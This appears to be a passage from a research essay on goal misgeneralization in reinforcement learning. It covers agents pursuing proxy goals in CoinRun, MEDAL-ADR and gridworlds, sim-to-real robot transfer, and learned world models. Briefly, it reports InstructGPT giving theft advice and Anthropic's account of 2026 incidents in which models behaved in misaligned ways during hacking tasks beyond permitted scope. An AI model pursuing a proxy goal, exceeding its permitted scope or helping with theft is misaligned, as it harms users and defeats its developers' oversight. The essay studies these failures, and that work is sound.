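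In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of their goal misgeneralization paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 standard levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they usually ignored the coin and touched it only by accident.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of almost 100 million levels and ten random seeds, and the agents again learned to run to the end. To check that the agents were not looking for the coin, the researchers made it invisible. The agents earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that they had been bumping into coins by chance. The two teams used different training algorithms, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the wrong goal persisted with a thousand times as many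 levels, as one would expect if every level has the coin in the same place.

Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the agents missed the coin less often as the percentage rose. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2% was enough to prevent the failure, and this was the smallest nonzero share tested. The fix requires changing few levels, but someone must first notice that the coin's position needs to vary.

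The researchers had noticed that the coin's position was fixed and moved the coin to cause a failure, so CoinRun is not an example of an unknown unknown. It does show that a benchmark intended for studying generalization can contain this kind of fixed feature.

In Koch and colleagues' version of the game with keys, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. As in the later grid world, the agents went out of their way to collect every key. But the game also displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures of keys. Presumably the display seldom held spare keys in training, when chests were plentiful. If so, the researchers' deliberate change to the ratio of keys to chests also changed what the display showed, perhaps unintentionally,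 and this second change produced a different wrong goal.

### A partner that was always right

The agent MEDAL-ADR provides the best candidate for a feature that nobody withheld on purpose. Another research team built it to study cultural transmission, or learning by watching others. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's failure as one found "in the wild".

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit several coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent doesn't know it at the start. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and it can see the rewards it has received. Sometimes a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, but it may vanish partway through an episode, so the agent has to remember the order and continue alone. Agents trained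 this way learned to follow the partner and usually visited the spheres correctly at the first attempt.

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) widens the ranges of chosen parameters as training goes on. Training also varied whether the partner was present, but the partner was always right when it was. An agent whose goal was to follow its partner would therefore do as well as one whose goal was to visit the spheres in the right order and that used the partner as a guide.

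Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 trials in 32-by-32-metre worlds with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert and lost reward at sphere after sphere, even though it could observe the negative rewards as they arrived. It ended with a score well below zero, far worse than an agent that moves at random or does nothing, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

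The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, changing another feature that had stayed fixed in training. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and pursued no recognizable goal. This was plain incompetence, whereas changing a different fixed feature had led the same agent to pursue a wrong goal. A designer therefore can't tell from a list of fixed features which kind of failure to expect from changing each one.

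Calling the partner's reliability an unknown unknown would go somewhat too far. The team that built the agent wanted it to learn from an expert, so they may have left out bad partners to limit the project's scope. As a remedy, they suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to copy. Unlike in the grid worlds, though, no one arranged the training to produce this failure.

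### Features that hold only for a while

Some features stay constant in training because episodes end before they can change. Shah and colleagues designed a game called Monster Gridworld to show this. The agent starts on a 14 by 14 grid with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. An apple gives a reward of +1, and a collision with a monster gives -1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision has no penalty and destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

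The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. During the first 25 steps there are almost always monsters nearby, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to similar behaviour. After that, a competent agent has often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting useless shields and gathered fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

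The researchers trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, until its performance stopped improving, so the agents with short episodes were not simply undertrained. These agents collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have, so they had not completely adopted the proxy. Training had given them some evidence about the true goal, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. Their behavior fell between the two goals, a possibility that the simple contrast between cheese and corner leaves out.

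Here the researchers withheld long episodes on purpose, but episode length is easy to overlook in practice because it is usually a setting of the training run and may not be among a level's parameters. The agent also creates the unfamiliar situation itself by getting rid of the monsters, so the outside world doesn't have to change.

A second designed example has no separate test phase. In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously in a world that is never reset. At first it chops too poorly to reduce the 10 trees by much, so chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually clears the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long time. The abundance of trees was a fixed feature only because the agent was incompetent. The agent did eventually learn to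 chop sustainably, since trees could still grow back, very slowly, even when none were standing. In other runs the researchers set that regrowth to zero, and the trees died out permanently.

### Language models

Gopher's redundant questions are also a designed case. Shah and colleagues' other language-model example, InstructGPT, was not designed, but its cause is uncertain. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

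Shah and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning included few harmful requests. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned about the same reward, and the innocence of the requests would have been nearly a fixed feature. But the raters had instructions to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. They may have preferred informative answers even when a request was harmful, in which case the model learned what they rewarded. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such requests were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the model's behavior is goal misgeneralization.

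More recent systems offer a clearer example of surprise, though it concerns testing. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. The addition suggests that earlier tests did not cover this situation well, and the gap was evidently unintentional. It does not show that every training task had a permitted solution. Anthropic also says it is working to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. To the extent that training rewarded the behaviour directly, the cause was faulty rewards and not a feature that training held fixed.

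## How far learned behaviour carries past the parameters that were varied

Many robot policies trained in simulation work on real machines, even though the simulator reproduces the machines' gears, cables and surfaces only roughly. Almost every such deployment changes features that nobody varied in training. According to the strong form of the objection, training inside Θ does not help with features outside it. If that were true of physical skills, these policies would routinely fail. There are two main explanations for why many of them work.

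### Effects that look like other effects

Suppose a designer trains a policy to drive a cart and varies the cart's mass between 1 and 3 kg, but never varies the motor. A motor force F gives a cart of mass m an acceleration of F/m. In deployment, the cart weighs 2 kg and its worn motor delivers only 80% of the force. Its acceleration is 0.8F/2 = F/2.5, the same as that of a 2.5 kg cart with an unworn motor. A policy that drives a 2.5 kg cart well will therefore drive this one well too, although motor wear was never a parameter.

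The match between the worn cart and the heavy cart can fail when something else changes. If the policy outputs a force command of 10 newtons against a headwind of 5 newtons, the worn cart accelerates at (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 metres per second squared, while the heavy cart accelerates at (10 − 5)/2.5 = 2 metres per second squared.

In *DROPO*, Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) tested this kind of substitution with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. They recorded 1,000 state transitions from the robot, about eight seconds of movement. They then made the torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator and let each method vary only the masses of the other three body parts.

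The DROPO method adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each mass to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. To do this, it puts the simulator into a recorded state, replays the recorded action with many different sets of masses, and compares the resulting spread of next states with what the robot did. With a correct torso, it recovered all four masses almost exactly and with almost no spread. With the wrong torso, it produced the following distribution.

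| Body part | True mass (kg) | Mean mass in training (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.534 | 2.534 (fixed) | none |
| Second part | 3.927 | 4.707 | 0.667 |
| Third part | 2.714 | 3.181 | 0.206 |
| Fourth part | 5.089 | 4.385 | 0.826 |

Two masses rose and one fell, a net gain of about half the missing kilogram. No single set of masses could reproduce the whole recording, so DROPO also widened the ranges. Over three random seeds, policies trained on this distribution hopped almost as well in the original simulator as a policy trained there. A method that fitted a single set of masses did much worse, so the spread evidently mattered. Another method produced much wider ranges, and its policies succeeded but moved more slowly.

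This test is fairly easy because the omitted feature was a mass, like the varied features, and DROPO had recordings from the target robot, which contained the effects of the correct torso. A designer could use the method without knowing what the simulator lacks, but only if the missing feature affects the recordings. Tiboni and colleagues note, for example, that DROPO cannot estimate the friction of an object that never moves in the data.

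Engineers now rely on such substitutions deliberately. *ArtManip* (2026), a project on robot hands that manipulate jointed objects, trained policies under several simulated settings of joint stiffness and damping. The researchers kept the settings whose policies could move the real joint and randomized around those. They do not assume that the joint's real stiffness and damping lie inside the resulting ranges. The simulated values only have to produce useful behaviour, and the researchers again needed trials on the real object to find them.

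### Learning about a level from inside it

A policy with memory can also use early observations in an episode to infer how its surroundings behave. If a cube slips more than expected, the policy can grip it differently from then on. The network's weights stay the same, but its internal state changes with each observation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts such policies, which infer the current condition from recent history, with policies meant to do well under every condition without identifying the current one.

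OpenAI trained a robot hand this way for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The researchers hypothesized that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment in a very large range, so it has to learn a general procedure for adjusting. They widened the range with automatic domain randomization. Training started in one simulation, calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm then repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It moved that edge outward if the policy averaged at least 20 successes and inward if the policy averaged 10 or fewer. By the end, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

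On the real hand, a policy trained for two weeks with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8 flips and face turns before failing, and one trained for the same time with automatic randomization averaged 3.8. The best policy, which trained for months on more hardware, averaged 26.8 and completed the equivalent of solving a fully scrambled cube in two trials out of ten. The last comparison does not separate the effects of wider ranges and longer training.

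The researchers then tested the hand under disturbances that were not part of its training. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several flips and turns under each condition. The researchers did not measure how much worse it did, so the tests show only that the policy could still manipulate the cube.

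Their simulated tests give a better idea of the mechanism. Over 10,000 trials of 50 flips each, the policy got about 1.6 seconds faster per flip during a trial, eventually taking roughly 4 seconds per flip. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then became less frequent, but the policy never fully recovered its original performance. It also did worse than in trials where the joint was broken from the start. The researchers suggest that its memory may have adapted too strongly to the intact hand.

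Some of these disturbances were closer to the training conditions than they sound. Training had varied the hand's friction, motor strength and joint ranges, and had applied random forces to the cube. A glove may therefore resemble an unusual friction setting, and a stuck joint may resemble one with a very small range. The policy's success may owe as much to this resemblance as to memory, and the experiments do not separate the two.

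The random forces were part of a deliberate attempt to prepare for effects that the simulator left out. Automatic randomization cannot vary an effect that nobody has modelled, so the researchers added a second network with random weights, which they replaced in every episode. It changed the hand's commands according to

a = (1 − w) · a_policy + w · a_random,

where w sets the strength of the disturbance, and it pushed and twisted the parts of the cube. In tests on other simulations, random networks prepared the policy better than an adversary trained to make it fail. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the disturbances. This method covers many unnamed faults in the motors with one parameter, which is a real reply to the demand that a designer list every fault. It still covers only faults that act through commands and forces.

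### Walking on unfamiliar ground and unfamiliar legs

Legged robots provide evidence from less controlled settings. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, on rigid terrain such as hills and steps (*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*). The controller had no camera and relied on measurements of the robot's own joints and movement. The real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. The controller may receive much the same signals when a plant catches the robot's leg as when the leg hits the edge of a step, so resemblance to the training terrain could explain part of this success as well.

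Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, went further and varied the robot's body. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and randomized their joints, masses and other properties. One policy had to control all of them without any input identifying the body. Its memory covered many seconds of experience, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall.

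They tested it in simulation on models of ten real robots it had not trained on, in 1,000 randomized environments per robot. The score is the average distance covered towards a target point, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

| Policy | Average score on ten unseen robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Policy told the robot's body structure, with short memory | 0.78 |
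| Policy with an older type of memory network | 0.37 |
| Policies trained on the test robots themselves | 0.99 |

Two of these robots bear directly on the strong form, because Liu and colleagues identify features of their bodies that lie outside Θ, so the generator could not produce them. The Berkeley Humanoid has two angled hip joints, where the generated two-legged robots had at most one, and the Unitree G1 has joint axes offset in a way that the parameterization did not include. LocoFormer handled both robots without practice, scoring 0.98 on the Berkeley Humanoid and 0.96 on the G1.

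The benefit of practice was largest for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The policy that knew the body structure but had little memory scored only 0.07 on this robot. The policy with the older memory network did worst overall, although it trained in the same way as LocoFormer, so varied training and some form of memory were not enough, and the design of the network made a large difference.

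In tests on real robots, the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot as it walked, which left it with three usable legs. Three-legged robots were outside the space the generator covered. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking again after two or three seconds. When they removed the lower legs of a robot, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then found that it could move forward with large swings of the thigh. It also learned to walk on stilts that made its legs much longer, relative to its body, than any in training. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that such recoveries happen but not how reliably.

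Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot. It also depended on people choosing what to vary, even though it generalized this far. Liu and colleagues list the hand-crafted space of robots as a limitation and hope that language models or other sources could generate tasks automatically.

### A guarantee that assumes the real system is included

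The success of these methods led researchers to try to prove when they must work. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) represent the simulator as a set U of decision processes, one for each setting of its parameters. In the terms used here, U is the set of levels in Θ. They assume that one member, M*, is the real environment, although the agent doesn't know which. All members have the same reward function.

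They then consider an ideal learner that finds the best policy with memory for levels drawn uniformly from U. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

Gap(π) = max over π′ of V(π′; M*) − V(π; M*),

which is its regret in the real environment. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the gap cannot exceed H. If U contains M environments, and an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, the ideal learner's gap is at most of the order of

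D √(M³ H log(MH)).

Ignoring the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of H. An episode 100 times as long has a bound only ten times as large, so the bound on average loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. The policy performs worse while it works out which environment it is in, then uses what it has learned for the rest of the episode.

Suppose some exploring policy loses at most C in every environment in U. Its average loss is then at most C, and so is the ideal learner's, because the ideal learner has the best average return. Each of the M environments has a weight of 1/M in that average, so the ideal learner loses at most MC in any one of them. The rest of the proof constructs an exploring policy with a small C.

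Memory and randomization are both necessary here. A policy without memory cannot work out which environment it is in, and a policy trained in only one environment gains nothing by learning to do so. The condition on D also matters because it rules out irreversible mistakes. A hand that drops its cube and cannot pick it up again violates the condition, and the gap can then grow in proportion to H.

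When the parameters are continuous, Chen and colleagues must also assume that the policy earns similar returns in similar environments. Their bound is then inversely proportional to the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Adding environments unlike the real one can lower that probability and so weaken the guarantee, even if the real one remains in the set.

The unknown-unknowns objection is to the assumption that M* belongs to U. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that engineers calibrate their simulators before randomizing them. That is reasonable for friction, which engineers know to measure, but it doesn't help with a feature they have overlooked.

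A standard argument allows for a small violation. Suppose the real system is outside U, but some member of U is so similar that, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next states differ by at most η when one adds up the absolute differences. If the rewards are the same and lie between 0 and 1, the policy's gap in the real system exceeds its gap in that member by at most

η H (H − 1) / 2.

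For an episode of 100 steps, an η of 0.001 adds at most about 5 to a gap that can never exceed 100. An η of 0.02 can add as much as 99, so the guarantee becomes nearly useless. This is a worst-case bound, but LocoFormer's results suggest that policies often do much better. The bound still shows that resemblance can be enough without an exact match, and that a small mismatch may add up over a long task.

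### Where the help runs out

Some unmodelled effects don't resemble the modelled ones. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) trained policies to turn a block in a simulated hand. Training randomized the physical parameters and added delays and noise to the hand's commands. The researchers then tested the policies in simulations that also had slack in the motors, wind around the block, and moments when the block got stuck. Performance fell in these simulations. A separate network was trained to predict what would happen next in the training simulations, and its error rose almost in step with the decline in performance.

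This prediction error could give a designer some warning of an unknown unknown in the physics. Measuring it requires recordings from the real system, but nobody has to name the missing effect. It would not reveal a wrong goal, because a network can predict every movement correctly without any information about why the policy makes it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that wider randomization did not always improve performance on the real hand. In one training run, two versions of a policy averaged 3.75 and 3.70 successful rotations, although the later one had trained on wider ranges. In another run, the average fell from 3.15 to 2.55 as the ranges widened, though a difference this small could be due to chance. OpenAI's earlier results had suggested a steadier improvement.

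*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but gives no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. A policy trained on very different dynamics may also become too careful to do a fast, precise task well, even on the robot it was designed for. Designers can't always tell whether a real system is near the training variations, because they can't measure how much it differs in a feature that nobody has thought of.

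There is more evidence about this distance in image recognition, where researchers often train a classifier on altered photographs and then test it on other alterations, such as noise, blur or changes of colour. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that training on altered images helped most when the test alterations were perceptually similar to the training ones. When they tested on new alterations unlike those in the standard benchmark, the advantage of several popular training methods shrank considerably.

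A year earlier, Taori and colleagues had compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Classifiers that were more robust to artificial alterations were often little or no more robust to natural changes, such as a different way of collecting photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse sets of images, which helped in several cases, though accuracy still fell substantially.

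In *LAION-C* (2025), Li and colleagues pointed out that the web images used to train modern models already contain blur, compression and many other defects in the older benchmark. A high score on that benchmark may therefore reflect practice on the same defects rather than general robustness. To avoid this overlap, they designed six stranger distortions. Current models found these difficult, yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

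That last result counts against the strong form, since the distortions were meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. But web data contains an enormous amount of unplanned variation. It would be risky to expect models to generalize as broadly from a level generator with a few dozen parameters, which contains only the variation its designer put there.

### A skill that carries over and a goal that does not

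The strong form of the objection is false as a claim about skill, because a policy can handle some features that nobody varied, especially if they act like varied ones or if the policy can learn about them from experience. But the robot experiments only test whether a policy can still do its task after something changes, not whether it still has the right goal.

The policy for the Rubik's cube hand receives the desired position of the cube as an input, and training constantly draws new targets. The goal was therefore varied thoroughly, and the tests with a glove and a blanket did not separate it from a proxy. LocoFormer's rewards combine a term for following a commanded speed with penalties for things like excessive force, and some terms depend on the type of body. Its success on three legs shows that the policy can still walk, but not what it would do if the command and some proxy for it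 required different actions.

The mechanisms that preserve skill may also help to preserve a wrong goal. The cart policy responds to a worn motor as it would to a heavier cart, which is harmless because the same action is right in both cases. But if a mouse trained only on yellow cheese is put in a maze with white cheese and a worthless yellow decoy, the decoy may look like the cheese in a familiar maze. The mouse would then use its skill at solving mazes to go straight to the decoy.

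A related limitation is that memory helps an agent correct a mistake only if the agent has evidence of it. A robot that misjudges its legs falls over, and it can use the fall as evidence on its next attempt. A mouse that pursues yellow things reaches the decoy without difficulty, so its movement gives it no sign of an error. It could learn from the missing reward only if it could observe rewards and had learned in training to treat them as evidence about its goal. Even then it might not, since the agent that followed the anti-expert kept following it from sphere to sphere despite having memory and being able to see its losses.

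A possible reason comes from probes of the Rubik's cube policy, which were small networks the researchers trained to read the simulated cube's properties from the policy's memory. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, the probes could tell whether it was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but they judged its mass correctly only 50 to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the faces. If memory mostly keeps what was useful in training, an agent whose training partners had all been honest would store little information about a partner's honesty.

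This also suggests how carry-over might extend to goals. If only some training partners were reliable, the agent would have a reason to judge each partner by its results, and might then cope with a kind of bad partner it had never met. But the designer would first have to think of varying reliability in some way. Variety of the wrong kind seems to help less, at least in CoinRun, where agents trained on almost 100 million layouts still ran past the coin.

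A direct test of whether variety in other features also improves an agent's choice of goal would keep a proxy and the true goal together in every training level while varying those features by different amounts. It would then place the two apart, record which one each agent pursued, and count failures of skill separately. The plain-background mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek came close, but did not isolate the effect of training. Until such experiments show an improvement, a robot's success in mud or on stilts is reason to trust its balance and to expect that it would pursue a wrong goal competently if it had one.

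## Richer simulators and learned world models

If Θ leaves something out, an obvious response is to make Θ bigger. A large enough level space might contain the missing variation even if nobody suspected it mattered. Developers can enlarge the space by writing a simulator with many more parts and parameters. They can also train a neural network on recordings of many environments and use it as the generator, so nobody has to list the parameters.

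### Random machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-dimensional physics simulator whose parts are circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. Joints can be rigid or turn, and those that turn may have a motor. Each shape has its own density, friction and bounciness. These parts are enough to make a car, a walking robot, a pinball table or a catapult. In every level, the agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one. It receives a reward of +1 for doing so and −1 if the green shape touches a red one, and either event ends the episode. A smaller reward for bringing the green shape closer to the blue one helps the agent learn.

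The generator starts with an empty room and adds shapes, some loose and some attached to existing shapes. It ensures that each level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and it discards levels that are solved if the agent does nothing. The largest levels have up to 12 polygons (including the floor, ceiling and walls), 4 circles, 6 joints and 2 thrusters.

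Many of these random machines can't do the task at all, and checking each one in advance is impractical. The SFL algorithm therefore scores levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate. The score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. SFL regularly tries out 12,288 random levels and trains on the 1,024 with the highest scores. However, it can overlook levels that would reveal a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner has p = 0 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so SFL would treat that maze like an unsolvable one, even though the mouse's regret there is high.

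Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 5 billion steps, then tested them on 74 hand-designed levels that they had not trained on. Agents trained on small levels solved most of the small hand-designed ones. Agents trained on medium levels solved fewer of the medium ones, and progress was slow and uneven on the large levels. Domain randomization on the large levels did worse than acting at random, and in preliminary experiments PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization.

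In one hand-made level, a car must first back away from its target to gain enough speed for a jump. The general agent made the jump in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level, whereas an agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never made it. A little extra training on the level then made the general agent reliable. This kind of result was rare, occurring on 2 of the 74 levels.

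The hand-made levels look very different from the random ones, but Matthews and colleagues note that the training generator could in principle have produced every one of them. They are therefore unsampled levels in Θ. Kinetix is good evidence that a wide Θ can teach skills that work across cars, walkers and pinball tables, and a billion steps on the large levels took only about 14 hours on one graphics processor. Kinetix doesn't test what happens when something outside Θ changes.

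Much stays fixed. The world is flat, its objects are rigid, the same action always has the same effect, and the agent sees everything. The network also receives a label for each shape's role, and the shape to reach always has the blue label. The designers did this deliberately because the label defines the task. But however many machines the generator builds, the agent has no reason to learn any other way of recognizing its target.

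### Worlds drawn frame by frame

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from what it has observed so far and what it does. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can act inside them as it would in a simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie models do this with video. In simplified form, they draw each new frame from

p_φ(frame t+1 | prompt, frames 1 to t, actions 1 to t),

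where φ stands for the weights that the network learned from its data.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) turns a text prompt, such as a description of a canyon in Iceland, into a scene that a person or a program can move through at 24 frames per second. It does not store a map or three-dimensional model of the scene. A tree is still there when the user turns away and back because the network draws on earlier frames, going back up to about a minute. The user can also type in an event while the world is running, such as a change in the weather or a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using these events to give agents practice with unexpected situations.

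Genie 3 outputs a stream of images. It has no information about what an agent in its world is trying to do, so it provides no reward.

Its successor, Genie 4, appeared as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to the Indian Express article *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it adds sound and spoken dialogue, simulates people and collisions more convincingly, and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Genie 3's developers had claimed consistency for several minutes, so the doubling probably refers to Genie 3's one-minute visual memory. A Gemini language model plans the steps of a scene and checks the frames.

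These models also have fixed features, although nobody chose them one by one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several limits of Genie 3, including a narrow range of actions, sessions of only a few minutes, and difficulty modelling several independent agents that interact. Any of these limits could hide a proxy like those in the earlier experiments. An agent trained in two-minute worlds, like the shield collectors trained in short episodes, gets no practice with anything that takes an hour to change. And if the model can't portray independent characters well, an agent may have trouble learning from it that some partners are unreliable.

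### Practice inside a generated world

So far, researchers have mostly used Genie's worlds to test agents trained elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2024) had its game-playing agent SIMA follow instructions in worlds that Genie 2 had made from a single image. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe a similar exercise with Genie 3 as a test of whether its worlds would be compatible with future agent training.

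The agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) is a Gemini model trained further on recorded human play and by reinforcement learning, initially in seven commercial video games and three research environments. It could still find its way to chosen places in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, though the team judged this by watching the agent rather than measuring a success rate. In Minecraft, which the agent also had not been trained to act in, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with 2 for the older SIMA. Knowledge from Gemini's original training evidently helped, but it was not enough by itself. Without the game training, Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% or 7.0% of tasks in the training games, depending on the model's size.

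The SIMA Team also describes the agent improving itself by training inside Genie 3 worlds, with other Gemini models proposing tasks and scoring the attempts. To assess the unknown-unknowns objection, we would need to know how such training changes an agent's behaviour in an environment that Genie did not generate, and in particular whether it changes which goal the agent pursues there. The Free Press Journal article *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. It reports Google DeepMind as saying that such worlds "could" train agents like SIMA.

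Other kinds of world model have been used to train agents for longer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the Dreamer agents, which improve their policies entirely inside a learned model and do well across many control tasks. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. Its agents train with a learned model that writes the environment's replies, and are then tested in the real environment. One such environment is ScienceWorld, a benchmark with 30 types of science task spread over ten rooms. The researchers give the learned model the objects' true locations and compute rewards from the real environment's state, so the model doesn't have to predict either.

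This is transfer from a model to the environment it imitates. It shows that a learned model can be accurate enough to train in, but not that it can contain variation the original lacked, since a perfect imitation of the yellow-cheese maze would contain only yellow cheese.

*Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35% average success on four real-robot tasks after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real-robot demonstrations. The world model is part of the policy, and the demonstrations come from an ordinary simulator, so the result provides little evidence about training in generated worlds.

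### New tasks and new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, make the general case for larger environment spaces. They define an environment as a set of executable rules,

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y).

S, A, T and O are the states, actions, transition function and observations, as before. Ω determines what the agent observes in each state, and Y contains the signals the environment returns, such as rewards or the results of software tests. A task exists within one environment and consists of a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success.

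By this definition, the 5 × 10^54 mazes in the mouse's world are tasks in a single environment, because the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese are starting conditions. The mouse could practise in them forever without encountering a slippery floor or a button that opens a wall. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of what people call environment scaling is this kind of task scaling, and that agents trained this way become brittle when the rules change.

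In their formal version, which also allows the agent time to adapt, V(π; E) is the average return of policy π over the tasks in environment E. Adding tasks in a familiar environment E₀ raises V(π; E₀). A general agent needs a high average of V(π; E) over a whole distribution p(E) of environments, and the two can differ by

Δ(π) = average over E of |V(π; E) − V(π; E₀)|.

A new rule set counts as a new environment only if the agent could act in some way that would produce different observations or signals than under the old rules. Rewriting a simulator's code without changing its behaviour therefore does not create a new environment.

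Zhang and colleagues claim that systems which turn text into worlds "directly expand the support" of p(E), meaning that they give some probability to training environments that previously had none.

Learned generators offer a stronger reply to the objection than Kinetix can, because they can vary features that the designer overlooked, which usually stay fixed in a hand-written simulator. If the recordings include white cheese, the generator may produce white cheese even if no one thought about colour. The scheduling assistant is a better example. Its developers had no reason to simulate a pandemic, but books and news archives describe many epidemics, so a language model playing the user could in principle produce someone who has to stay at home.

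Zhang and colleagues concede that careful human design is often the fastest way to get a trustworthy environment, and that more tasks may be enough for an agent if the rules will not change after deployment. Their claim is about agents that must cope with new rules.

Even for those agents, a wider p(E) need not help with a wrong goal. Suppose a generator produces a thousand rule sets with sliding floors, locked doors, darkness and reversed controls, and the cheese is the only yellow thing in all of them. A skilled mouse that seeks cheese and an equally skilled mouse that seeks yellow things make the same moves. V(π; E) is therefore the same for both in every environment, as are its average and Δ(π). Under the test proposed by Zhang and colleagues, these count as a thousand distinct environments, even though none of them separates the two goals.

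Conversely, white cheese may not count as a new environment. A white piece is a new starting condition if the cheese's colour is part of the state, but a change in Ω if the colour is part of the rule for rendering the state. This classification doesn't affect the objection, because the level separates the goals either way.

### White cheese in the data

In the maze, the two kinds of generator treat colour differently. Suppose a mouse that seeks yellow things always reaches yellow cheese and never finds cheese of another colour by accident. The shares in the table are invented for illustration.

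| Generator | Levels in which the cheese is not yellow | Average return lost by seeking yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that varies friction, mass and the number of obstacles | 0% | 0 |
| Simulator that also picks the cheese's colour from ten colours | 90% | 0.9 |
| Learned model with the prompt "a mouse in a maze with cheese" | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Learned model with a prompt that specifies white cheese | 100% | 1 |

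A hand-written simulator breaks a correlation thoroughly if someone includes the right parameter, because it can sample every colour equally often, however common each is in the world.

A learned model, by contrast, tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data. Pictures of mice with cheese probably show yellow cheese far more often than white. A model trained on them would give white cheese some chance of appearing, while the simulator in the first row gives it none. But if only 0.5% of levels contain white cheese, as in the earlier example, they may still be too rare for ordinary training to rule out a mouse that seeks yellow things.

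Selecting levels by regret could make up for this, as it did for rare mazes in the earlier experiments. This combination seems to me the most promising version of the reply because the data supplies variation that nobody listed and the algorithm finds the part that exposes a wrong goal. But it requires a reliable reward in every generated world, which Genie's stream of images doesn't provide.

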